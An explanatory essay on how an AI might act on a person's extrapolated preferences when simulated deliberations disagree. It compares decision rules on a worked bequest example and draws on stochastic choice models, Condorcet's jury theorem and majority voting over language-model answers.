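# Extrapolated human preferences as a probability distribution: what an AI should do when simulated deliberations of one person disagree

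## The problem, with a worked example

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people want. A person's instructions are an imperfect guide to what they want, because people can be misinformed, hurried or conflicted when they give instructions. Some alignment proposals therefore aim an AI at a person's extrapolated preference, meaning what the person would want after learning more and reflecting under better conditions. Nobody can observe this preference directly, so the AI has to infer it, for example by simulating the person's reflection and seeing where it ends.

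Suppose the AI ran that kind of simulation a hundred times for the same person, always from the same starting point, and the runs ended in three different conclusions. The instruction "Do what she would want on reflection" would then no longer determine what the AI should do, and the AI would need a further rule for getting from several conclusions to one action.

### What a person would want with more knowledge

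Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduced the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend to hand him that box, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B.

In Yudkowsky's example, if the friend simply obeyed, Fred would open box A, be disappointed, and predictably wish he had taken box B. He wanted the box with the diamond and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known it was in box B, he would have chosen that box himself. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

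This extrapolation changes only one of Fred's beliefs, and nobody doubts the result, so people skip the step and just say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need to spend years learning facts, whole academic disciplines and new skills, and answering moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky writes that after this education, different "Everett branches" of Fred would probably write different AIs. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, Everett branches are separate histories that develop from a single present, so these Freds would all have started with the same brain.

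Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, lists three ways to improve a single person's thinking: more true knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Knowledge matters when a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect the friend would ask for it if they could see inside. Hearing more arguments might lead a man set on revenge against the Capulets to give it up, after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Self-knowledge might stop someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, if a printout of their own emotions showed a good deal of bitterness. LessWrong's *Normative extrapolated volition* excludes influences that change a mind by hacking it, such as a spiral of pixels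 that happens to scramble a human brain.

Yudkowsky's full proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, extends this from Fred to everyone. Under it, a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Arbital describes this as a goal for an extremely advanced AI that its builders are confident they can aim, and advises against trying it on a first system.

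Alignment researchers still discuss coherent extrapolated volition, often as a proposal they depart from. *Position* (2026), which argues for holding AI to fixed standards such as honesty and competence, objects that it makes correctness depend on solving the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that helps people flourish, does not assume that extrapolating human flourishing leads to a coherent end point.

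### One person, many runs

Yudkowsky defines coherence in "coherent extrapolated volition" as strong agreement among many individual volitions, and he says that the target is the volition of a population, not of any one individual. Disagreement among simulated deliberations of one person is a different problem, and an AI that works for one person faces it even if nobody else's wishes are relevant.

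A single person may be a harder case than a population in one respect. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might predict some wishes of a planetary population much more reliably than one individual's. In his example, the AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition. Accidents of individual thinking can cancel out in a crowd. Simulating one woman repeatedly also gives a reliable figure, but knowing that she favours a hospital in 40% of her reflections, for example, doesn't settle whether to build her one.

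A run is one simulated deliberation of one person, from a fixed starting point to a conclusion. Spread, a term from Yudkowsky, is the degree to which runs of the same person end in different conclusions. His example is whether you will want a banana tomorrow. There is no spread if you predictably will or predictably won't, but there is if you predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on variables that are "quantum-random, deterministic but unknown, or computationally intractable".

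Yudkowsky distinguishes spread from muddle and distance. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who would not want the banana if they got it but would complain bitterly if they didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. These problems can occur separately. Every run might end in the same conclusion, but one the present person finds incomprehensible, so there is great distance and no spread. Or the runs might split evenly between two conclusions that the present person would find perfectly sensible.

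Chance events in the brain are one reason that runs from the same starting point can diverge. Yudkowsky holds that nobody can simulate a person perfectly, whatever the computing power, because quantum events push the same brain in different directions. He allows one exception, for a mind already uploaded to hardware that is sealed off from any measurement of the outside world. For an ordinary brain, each run has to assign outcomes to the chance events, and those outcomes may differ from one run to the next.

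The order and wording of arguments may also matter. A person can't consider everything at once, so each run presents the arguments in some sequence, and an early argument may affect how the person reads later ones. Arbital gives a related example of a person with circular tastes in pizza, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are inconsistent. Arbital adds that the answer might vary wildly with how one explains the inconsistency, and in that case recommends falling back on something simpler, such as whichever pizza the person would choose if offered all three.

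Mood is a more ordinary cause of disagreement. A person may give the same evidence about hospitals more weight when anxious about a sick relative than on a calm day, and a long simulated deliberation includes many anxious and calm days.

The simulator, the model or program that produces the runs, can also introduce variation. Programs that use random numbers usually start from a seed, a number that determines all their later "random" choices, so changing the seed can change the result. Yudkowsky joked about rolling thirteen dice to set the seeds of his AI and then auctioning them as the dice that determined the fate of the human species. Variation from the simulator may reveal nothing about the person, but it looks the same in the output as variation from any other source.

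### One answer or a distribution

Much writing on extrapolation assumes a single answer. In LessWrong's account, what is right for a person at one moment is a logical constant, the result of running the extrapolation on that person. People are uncertain about its value, much as they are about a far-off digit of pi, but the value is fixed. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* represents the answer as a function U(w), the utility of a possible world w, which is how good the person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a formal model of how people's preferences change as they deal with AI, assesses a whole course of events from the person's "terminal preference state", their preferences at the time T of evaluation. The model has one such state for each course of events.

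Fixing every detail of the simulated deliberation in advance, including the order of the arguments and the random seed, would preserve the single constant. But another seed could give a different result, and nothing about the person favors one seed over the other. Alternatively, the constant could be the full set of results with their frequencies. This is also unique and depends less on arbitrary details, but it doesn't yet specify what the AI should do.

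In his own essay, Yudkowsky describes the AI as extrapolating a range of possibilities rather than a single answer. He adds that, given quantum uncertainty, there may be no definite answer even in principle. For such cases, he mostly advises leaving options open. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares his proposal with philosophical theories of value that appeal to an idealised adviser. One commenter on that article writes of "multiple possible volitions (even within a single person)" and of the need for a procedure that turns them into a coherent output.

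The formal version needs only a small change to Arbital's. Let s be the person's state at the start, and let ω stand for everything that can differ between runs: chance events, the order of arguments, mood, and the seed. A run takes s and ω and returns a utility function u, which gives each option x a score u(x). The simulator draws ω at random for each run, which produces a probability distribution P over utility functions. The conclusion of a run is its top-scoring option, top(u). If every run has the same top-scoring option, there is no spread in the conclusions, even if the scores vary a little.

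Arbital's formula already contains an expectation, which is easy to confuse with the new one. In that formula, the AI picks the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w), given that it does a. This expectation covers uncertainty about what the action will cause, while P covers variation in U itself. An AI could know exactly what each action would lead to and still face a wide P. The notation also doesn't specify whether P describes ignorance about the person's one true preference or the lack of any such preference.

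### Ana's bequest

Ana has inherited money that can pay for a hospital (A), a forest (B) or a school (C), but she can't split it between them. She has no time to research the options, so she asks an AI to spend the money as she would want if she had researched them properly. The AI simulates 100 runs of her deliberation. At the end of each run, the simulated Ana scores the options from 0 to 100, giving the best 100 and the worst 0.

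| | Hospital (A) | Forest (B) | School (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 runs | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| 35 runs | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 25 runs | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Mean over all 100 runs | 40 | 42.5 | 77.5 |
| Lowest score in any run | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The example makes three simplifying assumptions. The AI knows what each project would achieve. The shares of 40, 35 and 25 are the true probabilities, not estimates that another hundred runs might shift. Finally, a score of 70 means the same in every run, which is a large assumption that some rules don't need.

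Four rules for acting on such a table are:

- The mode rule: do what the largest share of runs concludes. In symbols, choose the x for which P(top(u) = x) is greatest.
- The sampling rule: draw one run at random and do what it concludes. Each x then has a chance of P(top(u) = x).
- The averaging rule: score each option by its mean value across runs, E[u(x)], and take the highest.
- The agreement rule: act only on what nearly all runs support or accept; otherwise keep options open or ask the person. If acceptance means a score of at least t, and "nearly all" means all but a small share ε, then x passes when P(u(x) ≥ t) is at least 1 − ε.

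Under the mode rule the AI funds the hospital, the favourite in 40 runs against 35 for the forest and 25 for the school.

Under the sampling rule, the AI would fund the hospital with 40% probability, the forest with 35% and the school with 25%. If Ana ran the same AI again with a fresh draw, it could fund a different project.

Under the averaging rule, the school wins even though it is the favourite in the fewest runs. The hospital's mean score is 40, since it scores 100 in 40 runs and 0 in the other 60. The forest's mean is (35 × 100 + 25 × 30) / 100, or 42.5, and the school's is (75 × 70 + 25 × 100) / 100, or 77.5.

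Under the agreement rule, the result depends on what the AI counts as agreement. No option comes close to being the favourite in every run, so if agreement requires a shared favourite, the AI holds on to the money or asks Ana a question. But the school scores at least 70 in every run, while the hospital scores 0 in 60 runs and the forest scores 0 in 40. If the AI may act on an option that is merely acceptable across the runs, and a score of 70 counts as acceptable, it funds the school. If the threshold is 75, the school passes in only 25 runs, and the AI again waits or asks.

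The rules also use different parts of the table. Suppose the school scored 10 instead of 70 in the 75 runs where it comes second, and nothing else changed. Each run would keep its ranking of the options, but in those 75 the intensity of preference, meaning how strongly a run prefers one option to another, would change. The mode rule would still select the hospital and the sampling rule would still give chances of 40, 35 and 25%, because both depend only on which option comes top. But the school's mean would fall to 32.5, so the averaging rule would select the forest, at 42.5. No option would then score above 10 in every run, so with any reasonable bar for acceptance the agreement rule would have the AI wait or ask.

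## Models of why one person's choices vary

Ana's table records how often her runs reached each conclusion, but not why they differed. The reason matters to an AI that has to act on the table. If Ana wants different things in different moods, all hundred runs have some claim to represent what she wants. If she has one settled preference and her deliberations often fail to reach it, many of the runs are mistakes. A more unusual possibility is that she would rather not back any single project for certain.

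Since the 1920s, economists and psychologists have studied a smaller version of this problem called stochastic choice, in which a person who faces the same options several times picks different ones. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) sorts the models into random utility (the person's preferences change), bounded rationality (the person has stable preferences but sometimes fails to pick the best option) and deliberate randomisation (the person varies their choices on purpose). Researchers built most of these models for quick choices, often between small gambles, so they may not suit long simulated deliberations. The mathematics can still be applied to Ana's table, because it requires only options and their frequencies.

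A menu is the set of options on offer, and ρ(x, S) is the probability that a person picks x from the menu S. For Ana, ρ(A, {A, B, C}) is 0.40.

### Random utility

In a random utility model, a person always picks the best option by their own utility function, but chance draws that function afresh each time. This is the distribution P over utility functions from Ana's example, and the choice probabilities follow directly:

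ρ(x, S) = P(u(x) > u(y) for every other y in S)

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published an early model of why one person's choices vary, to explain comparisons such as which of two crimes is more serious. Thurstone assumed that each item produces an impression whose strength varies between occasions along a bell curve. If the average strengths are v(x) and v(y), and the difference between the two impressions has standard deviation σ, then the person chooses x over y with probability Φ((v(x) − v(y))/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are equal, the person chooses each item half the time. If they differ by σ, the person chooses the item with the higher average about 84% of the time.

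*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) replaces the bell curve with a list of rankings, each with a probability. Such a list is enough when the menu is finite, because only the order of the options affects which one a person picks. Ana's list has three rankings: hospital, school, forest (40%); forest, school, hospital (35%); and school, forest, hospital (25%). Her choice from a shorter menu is the highest-ranked option that remains. Without the school, the hospital still wins 40% of runs, but the forest wins 60%, because it is second in every run that ranks the school first.

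This calculation assumes that the runs would rank the hospital and the forest the same way if nobody had mentioned the school. That might not hold in a real deliberation, because thinking about a school could remind Ana of the children who would use the forest.

A model that allows any distribution over rankings might seem able to fit any behaviour, but it isn't. Adding an option to a menu can never raise the probability of picking one that was already there, because a new option can only take runs away from the old ones. Suppose that adding a shabby second hospital to the list led Ana to pick the good hospital more often, by making it look impressive. Marketing researchers call this a decoy effect, and no random utility model can reproduce it. With three options this is the only restriction. With four or more there are further inequalities, each of which amounts to a requirement that some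 probability is not negative. For example, the chance that the hospital ranks last among the three projects must be

1 − ρ(A, {A, B}) − ρ(A, {A, C}) + ρ(A, {A, B, C})

The formula subtracts the share of cases where the hospital beats the forest and the share where it beats the school, then adds back the share where it beats both, which it has subtracted twice. For Ana it gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6, which matches the 60 runs in which the hospital comes last. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a random utility model can produce any set of choice frequencies that satisfies all the inequalities.

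Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, extended the model to lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Each utility function in their model values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The main theorem of *Random expected utility* is an exact test. Choice frequencies fit the model if and only if they meet four conditions:

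- Monotone: adding lotteries to a menu never makes an existing lottery more likely to win.
- Linear: mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, changes nothing. If a tax claim has a 50% chance of swallowing Ana's money whatever she picks, her frequencies should stay as they were.
- Extreme: the person never picks a lottery that is just a mixture of other options on the menu.
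- Mixture continuous: small changes in the proportions of a mixture don't make the frequencies jump.

The "extreme" condition most clearly distinguishes random utility from deliberate randomisation. If Ana can choose the hospital, the forest or a fair coin toss between them, the runs that score either the hospital or the forest at 100 and the other at 0 score the toss at 50. The remaining 25 runs score the toss at 15, halfway between 0 and 30. A mixture's expected utility always lies between those of the options it mixes, so the toss never ranks first.

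On the random utility view, no run is wrong, because in each one Ana chooses the best option by the preferences she has in that run, and she has no deeper preferences that the choice could fail to match. Agranov and Ortoleva list the usual reasons for a change in utility as information, mood, social situation and framing, but these seem quite different from one another when the aim is to extrapolate what someone wants. If Ana favours the forest in one run only because she never came across the waiting times at the local hospital, then under the model she has a different utility function in that run. Most people would call this a gap in her knowledge that extrapolation should fill.

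Economists often use random utility models to describe groups of people. Daniel McFadden, who applied them to commuters choosing between cars and public transport in the 1970s, used the randomness to represent differences between people that the researcher can't see. Lu and Saito (2020), in *Repeated Choice*, work out when the same mathematics can describe one person. In their model, a hidden state, such as the day's mood, affects how impatient and how risk-averse someone is. The state changes by chance from day to day, but over a long enough period the share of days spent in each state settles to a fixed number. ρ(x, S) is then the long-run share of occasions on which x is the person's best option in the set S.

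Those occasions follow one another in a single life, while Ana's runs are alternative deliberations that all start from the same moment, so the two sets of frequencies may not match. If Ana's mood lasts for months and the AI starts every run on a bad day, the runs will over-represent her bad mood.

Lu and Saito also found that repeating a choice can change what a person chooses. They imagine a daily choice between $3 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. If someone thinks only about today, their share of safe choices equals the share of days on which they are risk-averse. But someone who looks ahead knows that a bad result today may be followed by a good one tomorrow, so the gamble feels safer. In some of Lu and Saito's numerical examples, a person who is almost always risk-averse takes the gamble more than 95% of the time. An AI that learned Ana's attitude to risk from her everyday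 habits could therefore badly misjudge how she feels about a bequest she can make only once.

### The Luce rule

A random utility model can have a great many moving parts, so researchers often use a simple formula instead. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) from a single assumption, now known as Luce's choice axiom. Suppose S is part of a larger menu T, and write ρ(S, T) for the chance that a choice from T lands somewhere in S. The axiom is that for every x in S,

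ρ(x, T) = ρ(S, T) × ρ(x, S)

In other words, a person chooses as if they first settle on a group of options, then pick from that group the way they would if the others had not been offered.

The formula takes two lines to derive. Let T be the full menu, assume every option has some chance of winning, and give each option the weight w(x) = ρ(x, T). The chance of landing in S is the sum of the weights of the options in S, so dividing both sides of the axiom by that sum gives

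ρ(x, S) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over all y in S)

Under the Luce rule, each option has a positive weight, and a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. An account of Luce's career in Decision Science News calls this the ratio rule. The ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on their own weights, so it stays the same whatever other options are available.

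Random utility leads to the same formula if the randomness has a particular shape. Let u(x) = v(x) + ε(x), where v(x) is fixed and the ε(x) are independent draws from the extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, for which the chance of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Now give each option an alarm clock that rings at time exp(−u(x)). A higher utility means an earlier ring, so the best option is the one whose clock rings first. With extreme-value noise, each clock behaves like a radioactive atom: it has a constant chance of going off in the next instant, at a rate of exp(v(x)). The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so

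ρ(x, S) = exp(v(x)) / (sum of exp(v(y)) over all y in S)

which is the Luce rule with w(x) = exp(v(x)). Economists know it as the logit model.

Ana's runs don't fit this model. With weights of 40, 35 and 25, the hospital should beat the forest in a straight choice with probability 40/75, or 53%, but in the runs the forest beats the hospital 60 to 40. The model's predictions for the other two pairs are also wrong.

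| Pair | Luce rule | Ana's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital against forest | Hospital wins 53% | Hospital wins 40% |
| Hospital against school | Hospital wins 62% | Hospital wins 40% |
| Forest against school | Forest wins 58% | Forest wins 35% |

The Luce rule goes wrong when the school drops out because it divides the 25 runs that had the school first between the hospital and the forest in the ratio 40 to 35. In the table, the forest ranks above the hospital in all 25 of those runs.

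The Luce rule can sometimes be checked without frequencies from the full menu. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* contrasts Luce's original axiom, which needs data from every possible menu, with a 1965 condition by Luce and Patrick Suppes that uses only pairs. Under the Luce rule, multiplying the pairwise choice probabilities around any three options must give the same product in either direction. For Ana, hospital over forest, forest over school and school over hospital give 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.60, or 0.084. The opposite direction gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.60, or 0.156, so her choices violate the rule. Most experiments don't cover every menu or even every pair, so the paper derives a test that works for any collection of menus.

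### A second, identical hospital

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu described a more basic problem. Suppose a customer choosing between two records takes a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times out of five. The shop then adds another recording of the same symphony, under a different conductor, which the customer likes exactly as much as the first. Under Luce's model, the three records have weights of 3, 2 and 2, so the chance of choosing Debussy falls from 60% to 43%. The customer would now usually choose Beethoven, only because the shop has two recordings of the symphony.

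Economists more often illustrate the problem with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then paints some of its buses red. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, they should still drive half the time and split the other half between red and blue buses. But the Luce rule gives the car, the blue bus and the red bus a third each, so it predicts that the commuter will drive less just because some buses were repainted.

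If a second hospital is added to Ana's menu, identical to the first in everything she could care about, the weights become 40, 40, 35 and 25, and the two hospitals together get 80/140, or 57%. Ten identical hospitals would together get 87%. In the random utility model built from Ana's runs, the hospitals' joint share stays at 40% however many there are, because any run that gives one of them 100 or 0 gives all of them the same number.

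In the alarm clock model, the Luce rule goes wrong because each hospital has its own clock with independent noise, so two hospitals have two chances for a clock to ring first. Random utility models in general don't need this independence assumption. They can correlate the noise on similar options, as in Ana's table.

Simulating long deliberations takes a lot of computation, so an AI might simulate only a few hundred, fit a Luce rule to the results and use that rule to predict choices from other menus. The AI's estimate of what Ana wants would then depend partly on how many versions of the hospital the list included.

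### One preference, with errors

Ana's table could also mean that she has one preference throughout and her deliberations don't always find it. In the simplest such model, called a tremble, she picks her true favourite most of the time and otherwise picks at random. A tremble would give the other two projects equal shares, but the forest has 35% and the school 25%, so a plain tremble doesn't fit.

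A more flexible version adds noise to fixed values. The person picks the option with the highest v(x) + ε(x), as in the alarm-clock model, but now v(x) is what the option is really worth to her and ε(x) is her mistake in judging it. The algebra is identical to that of a random utility model with the same noise, but a random utility theorist would say that Ana preferred the forest in that run, while an error theorist would say that she misjudged it.

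Psychologists have a more detailed account of where the noise might come from. The drift diffusion model, introduced by Roger Ratcliff in 1978, treats a choice between two options as a slow build-up of evidence. In Agranov and Ortoleva's version, each moment of thought updates a running total X:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t)

Here p and q are the options, α is a number between 0 and 1, and ε(t) is bell-curve noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Let p be the forest and q the hospital, and suppose that Ana truly prefers the forest by a small margin. A deliberation then goes like this:

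1. X starts at 0, with no evidence either way.
2. At each step, X moves up by the drift, α(u(p) − u(q)). The drift is small, because the forest is only slightly better.
3. X also moves up or down by a random amount. A memory of a crowded ward might push it towards the hospital, and a walk in the woods towards the forest.
4. If X reaches an upper threshold b, Ana picks the forest. If it falls to −b, she picks the hospital. Otherwise she goes on thinking.

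In the continuous-time version, the chance of picking the forest is 1/(1 + exp(−2db)), where d is the drift and b is the threshold. With a drift of 0.0405 and a threshold of 5, Ana picks the forest 60% of the time, after about 25 steps on average. If she is more careful and waits for a threshold of 10, she picks it 69% of the time, after about 95 steps on average. With a threshold of 20, she picks it 83% of the time, after about 330 steps.

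On this model, Ana really wants the forest, and the 40 runs that chose the hospital stopped too early, after a streak of misleading evidence. Requiring more evidence before choosing would reduce the spread, as long as the drift isn't zero. Unlike random expected utility, the model also allows a person to mistakenly pick a plainly worse option, such as a lottery that pays less than its rival on every roll of the die.

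In an error model, the most common answer is the best guess at the true preference if the noise on every option is independent and has the same distribution, because the option with the highest true value is then the most likely to be chosen. The same assumption implies that whichever of two options wins more often on the full menu also wins more often when they are the only two options. Ana's hospital beats the forest 40 to 35 on the full menu but loses to it 60 to 40 in a pair. Her table therefore rules out every error model with independent, identically distributed noise, including the Luce rule when people use it as an error model.

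An error theorist could reply that the noise differs between projects. Ana's hospital scores either 100 or 0, while the school always scores at least 70, so her judgments of the hospital would have to be much noisier. If the errors in each project's score average out to zero, its true value is its mean score, and the school has by far the highest mean. On that reading, Ana has wanted the school all along, and 75 of her 100 runs ended in a mistake.

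### Varying choices on purpose

Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, took a different approach, in which a person's choices can vary even though they have one fixed ranking of lotteries, with no noise in it. Choosing at random between two options is itself a lottery. If the person ranks this lottery above both options, they will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, because they prefer to randomize.

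A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. Expected utility can't represent this preference if the outcomes are only who gets the sweet, because it never values a lottery above its best outcome. A model of deliberate randomisation therefore needs another way of valuing lotteries.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors supply one in their cautious model, which Agranov and Ortoleva use to represent deliberate randomisation. A cautious person has a whole set W of utility functions for money and can't settle on one. To value a lottery p, they take each function v in W and work out the certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that v rates as highly as the lottery. They then value the lottery at the lowest of these amounts:

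V(p) = the minimum, over all v in W, of v⁻¹(E_p[v])

The person considers every possible mixture of the options on the menu and chooses the mixture with the highest V.

A mixture of two options can beat both, as in this example. Someone has a bill to pay and can't decide whether to plan for $20 or $60. Under the utility function v₁, each dollar up to $20 counts fully and each dollar after that counts a tenth as much. Under v₂, the threshold is $60 instead. Lottery p pays $20 or $100 with equal chances. Lottery q pays $60 with 90% probability and otherwise nothing.

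| | Certainty equivalent under v₁ | Certainty equivalent under v₂ | Cautious value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery p | $60 | $42 | $42 |
| Lottery q | $36 | $54 | $36 |
| Fair coin toss between p and q | $48 | $48 | $48 |

Lottery p does well under v₁ because it always covers the $20, but badly under v₂ because half the time it leaves the person $40 short. Lottery q has the opposite problem, since it covers the larger bill nine times out of ten but might pay nothing. A coin toss between them does fairly well under both v₁ and v₂, so its worst case, $48, is better than the worst case of either lottery. An even split is also the best possible mixture in this example. If asked to choose between p and q many times, this person would pick each about half the time.

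Ana's projects have no prices, so we can't calculate certainty equivalents, but her scores can stand in for money if they mean the same thing in every run. Suppose a cautious Ana can't settle on any of the three utility functions in her table and has to choose between the hospital and the forest. Each scores 0 under at least one of the functions. Her best mixture funds the hospital with 23% probability and the forest with 77%, which gives an expected score of at least 23 under every function. The random utility model had shares of 40% and 60% for the same pair. If the school is also available, Ana stops randomising, because the school guarantees 70 and no mixture does better. This kind of caution would therefore explain some spread in her choices between two bad compromises, but none when a good compromise is available.

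Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki study a more general formula, in which the person chooses the probabilities p(z) to maximise

(sum of u(z)p(z)) − (sum of c(p(z)))

The term c is a convex function that can reward spreading the probabilities out, perhaps because the person values variety or finds it tiring to commit to one option. If c(p) = p ln p, the best probabilities follow the Luce rule. With two options x and y, setting the derivative to zero gives p(x)/p(y) = exp(u(x) − u(y)), the same ratio that extreme-value noise produces.

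In all of these models, the person wants the mixture itself, so a single draw from it shows only part of their preference. Similarly, someone who saw only the result of the parent's coin toss might conclude that the parent has a favourite child.

### What frequencies leave open

In a straight choice, 60 of Ana's runs pick the forest and 40 pick the hospital. A random utility model fits if she prefers the forest 60% of the time. A drift diffusion model fits if she always slightly prefers the forest, with a drift of 0.0405 and a threshold of 5. A model with a reward for randomising fits if she wants a 60–40 lottery, which she does when u(forest) − u(hospital) is about 0.405 and c(p) = p ln p. All three models give the same frequencies, so extra runs of the same choice could not separate them, however many there were.

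An experimenter can help distinguish random expected utility from a taste for randomising by offering to settle a choice with a coin toss for a small fee. Someone with random expected utility would never pay, whatever their tastes at the moment, while someone who likes to randomise might. Agranov and Ortoleva ran this test, and some of their subjects paid. A refusal is harder to interpret, because people can randomise in their heads for free.

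Another method is to ask the same question several times in a row, telling the person in advance that it will be repeated. If variation comes from changing moods, answers given seconds apart should match, and someone who has finished weighing the evidence has no reason to weigh it again. Answers that still vary therefore point towards deliberate randomisation. Experimenters used to space out the repetitions without telling participants about them, and Coricelli describes back-to-back repetition as a more recent development. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the method cannot rule out random utility if a person's utility changes with every question, even an identical one asked seconds later.

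In a drift diffusion model, choice frequencies depend only on the product of the drift and the threshold, so a strong preference with hasty decisions produces the same frequencies as a weak preference with careful ones. Response times distinguish the two cases. They also help check the model, since choices between nearly equal options should take longer.

Even when random utility is the right model, choice frequencies may not reveal the distribution of rankings. Add a library (D) to Ana's menu, and suppose that half her runs rank the projects A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In a second case, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. The choice frequencies are the same in both cases for every menu. But the runs that prefer the hospital to the forest also prefer the school to the library in the first case, and the library to the school in the second. An AI can tell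 the cases apart by recording each run's full ranking, but not from how often each project wins. Choices between lotteries carry more information. In Lu and Saito's model, where every option is a lottery over what the person gets today and which menu they face tomorrow, the frequencies of pairwise choices are enough to identify the whole process by which the person's utility changes.

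## Following the most common conclusion

The mode rule makes most sense if Ana has one real preference and her deliberations sometimes get it wrong. Fred's diamond was in box B regardless of what Fred guessed. If there is a similar fact about which project Ana wants, each deliberation is a noisy reading of that fact, and the AI has to infer the fact from these readings.

The French mathematician Condorcet thought of elections this way in the 1780s. According to *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990), he believed that one choice is objectively best for society and that voters are sometimes wrong about which one, so a voting rule should select the option most likely to be best.

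### The jury theorem

Suppose that Ana has only two projects to choose from and really wants one of them. Each run finds the right one with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of runs n, the chance that a majority is right is

sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If p is 0.6, a majority of three runs is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that this chance keeps rising towards 100% as long as p is above one half. In a batch of 101 runs, the share of correct ones is usually within about five percentage points of 60%, so it rarely falls below 50%. If p is 0.4, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

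None of Ana's three projects is the favourite in as many as half of her runs. List and Goodin extended the theorem to such cases in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that each run then only has to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, so a 40% chance of choosing it can be enough. But a narrow lead takes many runs to detect. If the true probabilities were 40% for the hospital, 35% for the forest and 25% for the third project, the hospital would finish ahead of the forest in only about 70% of batches of 100 runs, and in about 96% of batches of 1,000.

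The theorem also requires a right answer that doesn't depend on the deliberation or the vote-counting method. Ana's case meets this condition if something about her today, such as her existing values, already settles which project she would want. If her extrapolated preference is whatever her reflection produces, no run can be wrong, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Errors that every run shares

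Ana's runs don't communicate, so one run's mistake can't spread to another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and surroundings as common causes of error among voters. Ana's runs share more than jurors do, because they all start with the same memories and blind spots.

Suppose every run reads the same briefing on two projects. There is a 75% chance that the briefing is sound, in which case each run is right 70% of the time. Otherwise it is misleading, and each run is right 30% of the time. A single run is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), but a majority of 101 is now right only 75% of the time, because it is almost always right if the briefing is sound and almost always wrong if it is misleading. A million runs would do no better. The AI couldn't tell from the votes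 whether the briefing was sound, since either kind produces a split of about 70 to 30.

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general version of this result in 2013. If voters are likely to be right in more situations than they are likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, but only up to a limit set by how often the voters' shared circumstances favour the right answer.

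Runs with separate random seeds are roughly independent once we hold Ana's starting state fixed. But for the most common conclusion to be reliable, each run must then be more likely to reach the right answer than any wrong one from that starting state. If Ana starts with a prejudice against schools, most of her runs may inherit it. A flaw in the simulator's model of Ana would have the same effect.

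### Voting over a language model's answers

AI researchers already use a form of the mode rule, called self-consistency. They ask a language model the same question many times, let it reason differently each time, and keep the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to different ones. Weighting each sample by the probability the model had assigned to it, adjusted for the sample's length, gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%. Without the length adjustment, accuracy was only 59.9%.

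Majority voting is still a standard baseline for competition mathematics. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) looks for methods that improve on it, and finds that a shortage of correct answers among the samples limits any selection method.

On harder questions, where a model's most likely answer can be wrong, voting can make a correct answer less likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and drew at least 64 samples per question. Choosing the most common answer instead of taking a single sample lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Even on the questions where the samples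 agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

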